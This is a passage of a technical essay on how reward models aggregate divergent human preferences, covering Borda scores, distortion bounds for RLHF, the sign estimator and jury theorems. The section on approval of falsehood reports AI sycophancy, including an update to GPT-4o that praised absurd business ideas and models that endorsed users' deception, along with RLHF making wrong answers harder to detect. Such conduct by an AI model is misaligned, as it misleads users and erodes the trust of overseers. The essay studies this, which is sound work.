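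These figures don't measure how common each type is overall, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because they couldn't see what preference anyone might have about a greeting.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons between answers after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were especially inconsistent, so the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency occurs when people see little difference between the answers.

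The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Most of the variance was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain, but a developer who knew an annotator's traits still couldn't predict their ratings well.

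Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but annotators rated it at least 15 points lower than the other in about 8% of cases. With only seven pairs, these percentages depend heavily on the researchers' view of which prompts are equivalent and which are more harmful.

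### Would removing inconsistent annotators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five annotators and compared those drawn from everyone with those drawn only from the more consistent half. The majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). It changed for another 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may explain the reported 18.6%, but the additional 11 come from removing the consistent annotators.

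The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points. That could still matter for prompts near the line between harmful and harmless.

A bigger problem is how this part of the study measures inconsistency. It takes an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compares their variance with the variance of random sets of that person's ratings:

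$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the same size}}$$

Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One annotator rates all of them 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, dividing the variance of the five ratings by that figure gives a ratio of 0 for the first annotator and 0.8 for the second. The second seems less consistent but may have read the prompts more carefully. The second also gives a lower average rating, which fits the correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm rating. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary somewhat within a theme.

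Someone who changes their mind about the same answer may still have a real view. An annotator judging the advice about the dying father might give more weight to honesty on Monday and to kindness on Thursday, while caring about both throughout. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for such ambivalence and give one example from PRISM, in which an annotator scored an answer 63 and later 85. The answer agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The researchers took the moderate scores as a sign of ambivalence, but someone who feels strongly both ways could also give extreme scores. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical.

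Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. Their evidence that some labels are empty is convincing for greetings, but much less so for moral questions. If developers removed everyone who wavered on moral questions, they could end up with annotators who were merely more certain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

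Asking people for their reasons would help distinguish ambivalence from having no view, although they can invent reasons afterwards. The signs in the table below are also fallible, and a single case can have several causes. "Averaging" here means combining many people's labels into one score.

| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | Does averaging help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or overlooked error | The annotator changes the label after checking the answer | Yes, if most people notice the error |
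| Nearly equal answers | People call the difference slight and often switch when asked again | Yes, though little depends on the result |
| Ambiguous request | Adding a detail to the prompt ends the disagreement | No, because people are judging answers to different questions |
| Different tastes | Each person makes the same kind of choice repeatedly | It estimates how popular an answer is, but hides who wants what |
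| Conflicting values | Choices are stable and fit the person's other moral views | It shows the balance of opinion without settling the conflict |
| Different understanding of the instructions | Defining a word such as "helpful" ends the disagreement | No, the instructions need changing |
| No preference | Choices change at random, and people choose "no preference" if they can | Only if the random choices don't lean one way, for example towards the first answer |
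| Judgment formed on the spot | Choices change with the wording or the order of the answers | Only if the wording and order vary between people |
| Ambivalence | Choices change, and the person can give good reasons for both | It shows the overall balance, but hides that individuals are torn |

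## Does a score learned from pooled choices measure average utility?

Combining many people's labels shows how popular an answer is, and the reward rises when more people prefer that answer. But a developer who wants a system to do its users as much good as possible needs to know each answer's average utility. The answer with the highest reward is not, in general, the one with the highest average utility, even when every annotator chooses honestly and the developer has unlimited labels.

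### Rewards rank answers by how often they win

Suppose a developer has $m$ answers to one prompt, compares every pair equally often and collects unlimited labels. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of people who choose answer $a$ over answer $c$. The Borda score of an answer is its average rate of winning against the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to these labels put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores do. In a Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. In 2005, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that any voting rule that scores candidates by rank is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of noisy voters, and in 2014 Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal related the Bradley-Terry fit to the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues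 extended the result to labels from people who want different things.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the average loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) - p(a,c)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every answer } a$$

The first term in the bracket is the rate at which the model predicts that $a$ beats $c$, and the second is the observed rate. So the fitted model matches each answer's total wins, although it may get individual pairs wrong. If $r(a) > r(b)$, the model predicts that $a$ beats any third answer more often than $b$ does, and that $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time. So $a$ has the higher predicted total, and because predicted and observed totals are equal, it also has the higher Borda score. If the two rewards are equal, the totals are equal too.

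An answer that loses every comparison, like the students' off-topic answer C, has no best score, because lowering its score always improves the fit. A small penalty on scores far from zero fixes this. The penalty adds a term that also increases with $r(a)$, so the proof still works.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an option equaled the number itself. Above 0.8, utility was twice the number for half the people and zero for the other half. Average utility therefore rose steadily to 1, while the Borda score dropped from 0.90 to about 0.45 at 0.8, where opinions split. The fitted scores followed the Borda score.

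The theorem describes the scores that minimize the standard loss, which a real reward model only approximates. It assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but training a neural network to raise one answer's score usually changes others too. This restriction is why a reward built from weighted features can violate the Pareto condition, which Borda scores always satisfy. Preference data are also too sparse to cover every comparison.

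### How the students' best answer loses

The student example adapts a case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a chatbot for college applicants learns to say little about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The table adds two answers to the original three. D covers only grants, and E is a slightly worse version of the general tips in A.

| | Well-off (60%) | Poorer (40%) | Average utility | Borda score: A, B, C | Borda score: A to D | Borda score: A to E |
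|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general tips | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| B: tips and grants | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C: off topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: grants only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| E: worse general tips | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 | | | 0.55 |

With the original three answers, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and always beats C, so its Borda score (its average win rate) is 0.80. B beats A in 40% of comparisons and always beats C, so its score is 0.70. A's fitted reward exceeds B's by about 0.41, although B's average utility is much higher.

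Adding D and then E reverses the order of A and B twice, although no student's preference between them changes. Everyone prefers B to D, but only the well-off students prefer A to D, so adding D helps B more and raises its fitted reward to about 0.3 above A's. Adding E puts A back above B, because everyone prefers A to E but only the poorer students prefer B to E.

Even without adding a new answer, the developer can change whether A or B gets the higher reward by changing how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Suppose the developer draws the two answers in each comparison independently from A, B, C and D, and A and B come up equally often. Then B gets a higher reward than A only if D comes up more than half as often as A. Average utility doesn't depend on how often annotators see an answer.

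In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 of the questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The respondents weren't choosing between chatbot answers, and the researchers had to infer the utilities from a model of choice. Still, the result suggests that the example of the students isn't merely contrived.

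Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may also have an incentive to misreport what they want. With the original three answers, the poorer students, if they understood the rule, could pretend to prefer the off-topic C to A. A would then beat C only 60% of the time, which would lower A's Borda score to 0.60 and put B first with 0.70. Few annotators today know enough about the training data to try this, but the possibility gives a developer another reason not to read the scores as measurements of benefit.

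### Why ratings reveal an average and comparisons don't

Suppose the developer asks each student for a number, the utility of each answer, and fits a score $r(a)$ by least squares. The average squared error for an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(a) - u(a))^2\big] = r(a)^2 - 2\,r(a)\,\bar u(a) + \mathbb{E}\big[u(a)^2\big]$$

where $u(a)$ is one student's utility and $\bar u(a)$ is the average. The expression is lowest when $r(a) = \bar u(a)$. For answer A, 60% of students report 0.6 and 40% report 0.1, so the best score is 0.40. For B it is 0.70. The method needs everyone's numbers to be on the same scale, which is a strong assumption about people, but given that assumption it finds the average.

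A comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score also averages over people, but it averages their rankings rather than their utilities. If a student's favourite of A, B and C gets one point, the middle answer half a point and the last nothing, then A averages $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$ and B averages 0.70, the same as before. A and B are half a point apart for every student, but their utilities differ by 0.1 for a well-off student and 0.9 for a poorer one.

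No algorithm could recover the lost information from these labels. If the poorer students valued B at 0.2 instead of 1.0, B's average utility would fall to 0.38, just below A's. But they would still rank the answers B, A, C, so every label would stay the same. Any method that uses only the labels must give both populations the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general and warn developers not to treat learned scores as average utilities.

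Protecting minorities with a lot at stake from being outvoted wouldn't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, P, Q and R, in which, for each pair, most people prefer the option with the higher average utility.

| Share of people | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

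P beats both Q and R by 60 to 40, so its Borda score is 0.60. Q loses to P but beats R by 90 to 10, so its score is 0.65. Q therefore gets the highest reward, because it beats R, a weak option, by a wider margin than P does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that learned rewards rank answers in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers, provided the distribution isn't too unusual. These conditions might hold for annotators who judge every answer with the same amount of random error. They don't hold for the students, because those who value A less than average are the same ones who value B more.

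### Majority labels produce a different ranking

If the developer keeps only majority labels and each pair has enough annotators, every $p(a,c)$ becomes 1 or 0. The proof of the Borda theorem still applies, but an answer's win total is now the number of rival answers that a majority likes less. Ranking answers this way is the Copeland rule, another established voting method.

Among answers A to D, the well-off majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins three contests and B wins two. A reward model fitted to the majority labels therefore puts A first, whereas one fitted to all the labels puts B first. When the majority labels contain no contradictions, training can also keep lowering the loss by spreading the scores further apart, until something such as a penalty or early stopping prevents it. The reward model may then predict that nearly everyone prefers A to B.

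Real panels are small, so their majorities depend partly on chance. If three random students judge each pair, the majority picks A over B 64.8% of the time, and with five students it does so 68.3% of the time. Using A to D again, B has the higher average win rate with panels of three (0.78 to A's 0.77), but A is ahead with panels of five (0.79 to 0.77). Which answer the system learns to give would therefore depend on how many annotators per pair the budget covers.

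### How slips reveal strong preferences

So far, the students have always picked the answer they prefer. If they sometimes pick the other answer by mistake, and do so more often when the difference in utility is small, pooled labels contain some information about how strongly people feel. Suppose each student follows the logistic rule with rationality parameter $\beta = 5$. A well-off student, whose utilities for A and B differ by only 0.1, picks A 62% of the time. A poorer student picks B 99% of the time. Across all the students, B gets 62% of the labels, so the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the higher average utility. As $\beta$ rises, the well-off students make fewer mistakes, and when it passes about 16, A gets the majority of the labels again.

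If the probability of a choice rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, pooled labels would rank answers perfectly. With some slope $k$, each person would choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\tfrac12 + k\,[u(x) - u(y)]$. Averaging over people would give

$$p(x,y) = \tfrac12 + k\,[\bar u(x) - \bar u(y)]$$

which is above one half exactly when $x$ has the higher average utility. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero but flattens out, since nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, a poorer student's preference between A and B is nine times as strong as a well-off student's, but it moves the probability only four times as far from one half. At $\beta = 30$ it moves it only 1.1 times as far.

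Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the differences in features follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is proportional to the variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, averaged over comparisons, where $p$ is the probability that they pick a given answer. The variance is 0.24 when someone picks one answer 62% of the time and 0.01 when they pick it 99% of the time, so people with the strongest preferences count least. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it, and the reward model favours the option however much it harms the 30%.

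### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a limit on the damage by assuming that every utility lies between 0 and 1. They define the distortion of a training method as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 that in the worst case it achieves half the possible average utility. If there is a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, the worst case also covers every reference model and every limit, and the best policy must respect the same limit. Each person chooses by the logistic rule with their own utilities and a shared $\beta$.

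To bound the distortion, Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. For any two answers, this gives

$$p(x,y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y)$$

Let $y$ be the answer with the highest average utility. If $x$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $y$, the left-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging gives

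$$\frac{\bar u(y)}{\bar u(x)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2} \quad \text{for large } \beta$$

The fraction divides the curve's slope at zero, where it is steepest, by its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference. Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. In that case, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

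If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a better ratio when there are many answers. Suppose $\beta = 4.6$ and 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority picks the special answer over another 99% of the time, and the majority does so 39% of the time. Every pair of answers therefore splits the labels 50 to 50, and a developer could find the special answer only by guessing. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others has 0.081, so the ratio is 2.3. Making the majority's utilities smaller brings the ratio up to 2.34.

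Several comparisons from the same person could reveal the special answer, because the people who choose it over one rival also choose it over the others. But the bound still holds for any method, including RLHF, that rarely picks an answer that loses to every rival.

RLHF can do worse than 2.34. Without a KL limit, it gives the answer with the highest Borda score, which may lose a direct comparison with the best answer, so the argument above doesn't apply. Gölz and colleagues have to use their inequality twice, which squares the bound, giving about 5.5 for $\beta = 4.6$. They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies instead of maximising a score.

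| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |

The results without a KL limit also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between two anonymous models. Users have different tasks and tastes, so the top model may not be the most useful on average. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, which worries Gölz and colleagues because Bradley-Terry scores depend on which models users compare.

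The exponential result for RLHF relies on a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the reference model gives. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, with $\beta = 10$. One person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Annotators almost always choose c over either alternative, but they choose b over c very slightly more often than they choose a over c, because the minority chooses b so reliably. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference model also almost never gives c, the KL limit keeps the policy from switching to c, and the policy gives b instead of a, even though b's average utility is 1/500 of a's.

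With these numbers, this would happen only if c appeared in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as a or b but was almost absent from the reference model's own answers. The distortion can be infinite if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, for example if some answers are mostly paired with particular others.

### The reply that RLHF is decent

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that the mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the original result. The paper analyses a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model gives it. In what the paper calls a representative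 regime of KL strength, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the reference model itself, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$, and no method can guarantee an improvement of more than a constant factor.

Because $B$ is a logarithm, moderate mismatches do little harm. If an answer appears 20 times as often in the comparisons as in the reference model's output, its log ratio is 3, and even at 1,000 times as often it is only 6.9. Developers come close to the ideal condition when they ask annotators to compare fresh answers from the model they are about to train, but they may not when they reuse a public dataset. MultiPref, for instance, contains answers from six AI models, and a different model might hardly ever produce some of them.

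The reply makes the exponential result much less alarming for ordinary practice, but it doesn't show that RLHF maximises average utility. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* claims that without a mismatch RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", but the theorem compares RLHF with the best guarantee that any method can give. For $\beta = 4.6$, even that guarantee allows a policy to achieve only 43% of the possible average utility in the worst case. In the students' example, with $\beta = 20$ and the original three answers, RLHF without a KL limit still gives A, so the students get an average utility of 0.40 when they could have 0.70. The ratio of 1.75 is well within a bound proportional to 20.

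### Recovering the average with an assumption about tastes

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the order of average utilities from anonymous labels by assuming that tastes are symmetric. This means that if some people's utilities differ from the average in one direction, equally many people's differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Normally distributed tastes, a standard assumption in economics, meet this condition. If $x$ and $y$ have the same average utility, the people who lean towards $x$ balance those who lean towards $y$, so the labels split evenly. Otherwise, the answer with the higher average utility gets more than half the labels.

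Even under this assumption, the standard fit can rank the answers wrongly, because it adds up each answer's rates of winning against the others. The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of the labels on which the chosen answer has the lower score, and looks for the scores that minimize this count. With symmetric tastes and unlimited data, those scores rank the answers by average utility.

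Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real users, without forcing their tastes to be symmetric. Compared with standard RLHF, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true directions of average preference from 63 to 41 degrees. An error of 41 degrees is still large, and simulated people may disagree in more regular ways than real people do.

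The students' tastes aren't symmetric. B's utility is 0.2 below the average for 60% of them and 0.3 above it for the other 40%. If the students reliably choose what they prefer, the sign estimator ranks A first because 60% prefer it, as majority labels would. Symmetry is least plausible when an answer matters a great deal to a minority and very little to everyone else, which is also when the difference between popularity and average utility matters most.

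### What information about annotators restores

Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels, even when people make random slips. They then ask how much a developer would need to know about who gave which label. Their methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. In this setting, DPO also ranks answers by Borda score.

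A small improvement needs only pairs of labels that the developer knows came from the same person. Let $\Delta$ be one person's difference in utility between two answers, and $\bar\Delta$ its average over people. The standard fit treats the pooled share as if it were $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues add a correction for how much people differ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

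Here $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the logistic function bends. Labels can reveal the variance if they are linked to the people who gave them, but not if they are anonymous. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.58, two independent choices by the same person both favour A 34% of the time. If 60% of people choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.1, this rises to 49%, although the pooled share is still 0.58.

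In a synthetic test with three groups, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average utility. But the approximation works best when people's differences in utility are close to the average. For the divided population just described, $\bar\Delta$ is 0.44 and the real pooled share is 58%. The formula gives 61% without the correction and 49% with the correction and the true variance, so the correction makes the estimate less accurate and wrongly puts it below one half. It could therefore mislead a developer when groups firmly oppose each other.

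A much richer dataset, with a label from every type of user on every comparison, allows an exact solution. Suppose each panel consists of three well-off students and two poorer ones, in proportion to the population. Under the logistic rule, each student's odds of choosing B over A are $e^{\beta[u(B)-u(A)]}$. If they choose independently, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{all five choose B})}{P(\text{all five choose A})} = e^{\beta \sum_i [u_i(B) - u_i(A)]} = e^{5\beta\,[\bar u(B) - \bar u(A)]}$$

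Unanimous panels therefore reveal the difference in average utility. With $\beta = 5$, the odds in favour of B are $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800 to 1, which corresponds to the true difference of 0.30.

However, only about 5% of these panels would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every case on which the types disagree. The calculation also depends on the logistic rule holding for very rare choices. All five students would choose A in only about 3 in 100,000 panels, and a few careless clicks could easily distort that count.

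Shirali and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Reward models agreed with the true average utility in 93.9% of test cases when trained on unanimous labels, and in 89.6% with ordinary training on anonymous labels. For policies trained by DPO, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. Ordinary training did fairly well, but the simulated users disagreed only about length. The researchers could also generate new labels until all three types agreed.

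They suggest a more practical method for developers who know each annotator's type. The developer trains a separate reward model for each type, averages the scores according to each type's share of the population, and uses the result to relabel the comparisons. This keeps the cases on which people disagree, but it requires training and storing several models. For the students, it would also mean asking annotators about their family's income.

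## Is the answer with the highest average utility the correct one?

Suppose a developer overcame these obstacles and knew every answer's average utility exactly. For the students who asked how to pay for university, the general tips (A) would have an average utility of 0.40, and the answer that also covers grants (B) would have 0.70. That wouldn't by itself show that B is the correct answer. B's higher average might be evidence that it is correct, or it might be what makes B correct, if the correct answer is simply the one that does people the most good. It might also have nothing to do with correctness, since people can be happier with a false answer.

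### When many judgments point to the truth

In 1785 Condorcet gave the best-known argument for treating many people's judgments as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number $n$ of judges vote independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

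If each judge is right with probability $p = 0.6$, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. If $p = 0.4$, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

So the judges must be competent, meaning right more often than not, and independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret vote doesn't make them independent, because they may all have relied on the same evidence. Suppose 101 annotators check answers against the same website. For 75% of questions the website is helpful, and each annotator is right with probability 0.7. For the other 25% it is misleading, and each is right with probability 0.3. Each annotator is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 75% of the time, and hiring more annotators wouldn't help.

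Dietrich (2008) argues that nobody is ever justified in assuming both competence and independence. In the website example, the annotators' errors are independent once one knows whether the website is misleading, but the annotators aren't competent on the questions where it is. Across all questions, they are competent, but their errors aren't independent.

With more than two answers, a developer can estimate the true ranking by finding the one that would make the votes most probable. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with a correct rule for finding it. Suppose that out of ten annotators, four rank three answers A-B-C, three rank them B-C-A and three rank them C-A-B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. If the annotators just have different tastes, none of these rankings is the true one. But suppose there is a true ranking,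 and each annotator orders any given pair correctly with probability 0.6, apart from having to give a consistent ranking. The ranking A-B-C matches 18 of the 30 pairwise judgments, while B-C-A and C-A-B match 16 each. The votes are therefore $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$ times as probable if A-B-C is the true ranking as if either of the other two is.

Young adds that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of which option is best. Reward models rank answers by Borda score, so their top answer can be a good estimate of the correct answer when there is one. Conitzer and Sandholm provide weaker support for this. They proved that for every rule that scores candidates by rank, some pattern of voter errors justifies the rule, but annotators may not make errors in that pattern. They also proved that the Copeland rule, which a developer ends up with by training on majority labels, is not a maximum-likelihood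 estimate under any model in which voters err independently and with the same error probabilities.

Utilities are a less direct kind of evidence than votes about what is correct. One can write person $i$'s utility for answer $a$ as

$$u_i(a) = q(a) + b(a) + e_i(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is how good the answer is by the standard of correctness, $b(a)$ is how much people on average like or dislike it for other reasons, and $e_i(a)$ is the person's own departure from the average. The personal departures cancel out, so the average utility is $q(a) + b(a)$. However many people the developer asks, $b(a)$ remains.

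Francis Galton's data from a cattle fair in 1906 had little of this problem, because the visitors who guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter had no reason to want a heavy ox. Their median guess was within 0.8% of the true weight. People who ask whether their business plan is good, however, usually hope for a particular answer.

Finding the truth and finding the average utility also require different weights. If independent judges differ in competence and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule for finding the truth gives each judge a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge is right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% judge can outvote five 60% judges. In average utility, people count for more when they have more at stake, whether or not they are well informed.

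### When people approve of a falsehood

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear, is a clear practical example of a large $b(a)$. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people would choose it. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

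In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily, even praising absurd business ideas, that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

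The problem extended beyond one update. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a short conversation, not what they later did, but they are good evidence that people can approve of an answer that makes them behave worse.

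Training can also make false answers harder to spot. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. After RLHF, the model's answers were no more accurate, but people mistook wrong answers for correct ones more often.

Some of what users like about an agreeable system may really benefit them. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of its targeted tests, compared with 14.5% for the earlier model. But many users complained about losing GPT-4o, often because they missed its warmth, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. A system can be warm without saying anything false, so users who prefer warmth don't necessarily prefer falsehood.

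A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that does the most total good, can treat most of these cases as measurement errors. Someone might love hearing that their business plan is brilliant, give the answer a thumbs-up, and then lose their savings. The thumbs-up measured only their pleasure at the time, and a developer who knew their exact utility would have given the answer a low score.

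That reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a man asks whether his dog suffered before it died. The vet's notes show that it did, but he will never read them, and he would rather be comforted than informed. If telling him that the dog didn't suffer harms nobody, this false answer may have the highest utility for everyone concerned, even on a complete and accurate measure.

### Could it be right to give the answer that does the most good?

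The utilitarian can agree that the comforting answer is false and still think it is right to give it, because whether an answer is true and whether someone should give it are separate questions. Average utility couldn't plausibly determine what year the *Titanic* sank, but it might determine what a chatbot should tell someone.

Even this more limited claim needs an argument. Drawing on David Hume, Spizzirri argues that facts alone never show what ought to be done. B's average utility of 0.70 is a fact about the students, but "the system should give the answer with the highest average utility" is a moral principle, which no number of preference labels could establish. The principle may still be true, but anyone who relies on it has to justify it in some other way.

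John Harsanyi offered some in 1955. Aouad and colleagues cite his theorem to justify average utility as the target for reward learning and note that economists have mostly added utilities up since he proved it. The theorem concerns lotteries, which give different outcomes with stated probabilities. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is a lottery over answers. The theorem has three premises:

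- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so one can describe that person as maximising expected utility.
- The group's preferences, or those of somebody judging on its behalf, satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility $W$ must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

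$$W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots + a_n u_n + c$$

By the third premise, two policies that give every person the same expected utility must also have the same $W$, so $W$ depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two policies would give them, and by the second premise, $W$ is also halfway between its two values. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with any other odds, so $W$ must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. If the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

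Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that this isn't yet utilitarianism, and John Weymark developed the objection in detail in 1991. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe how a person chooses between risky options, but they needn't measure how much good each outcome does.

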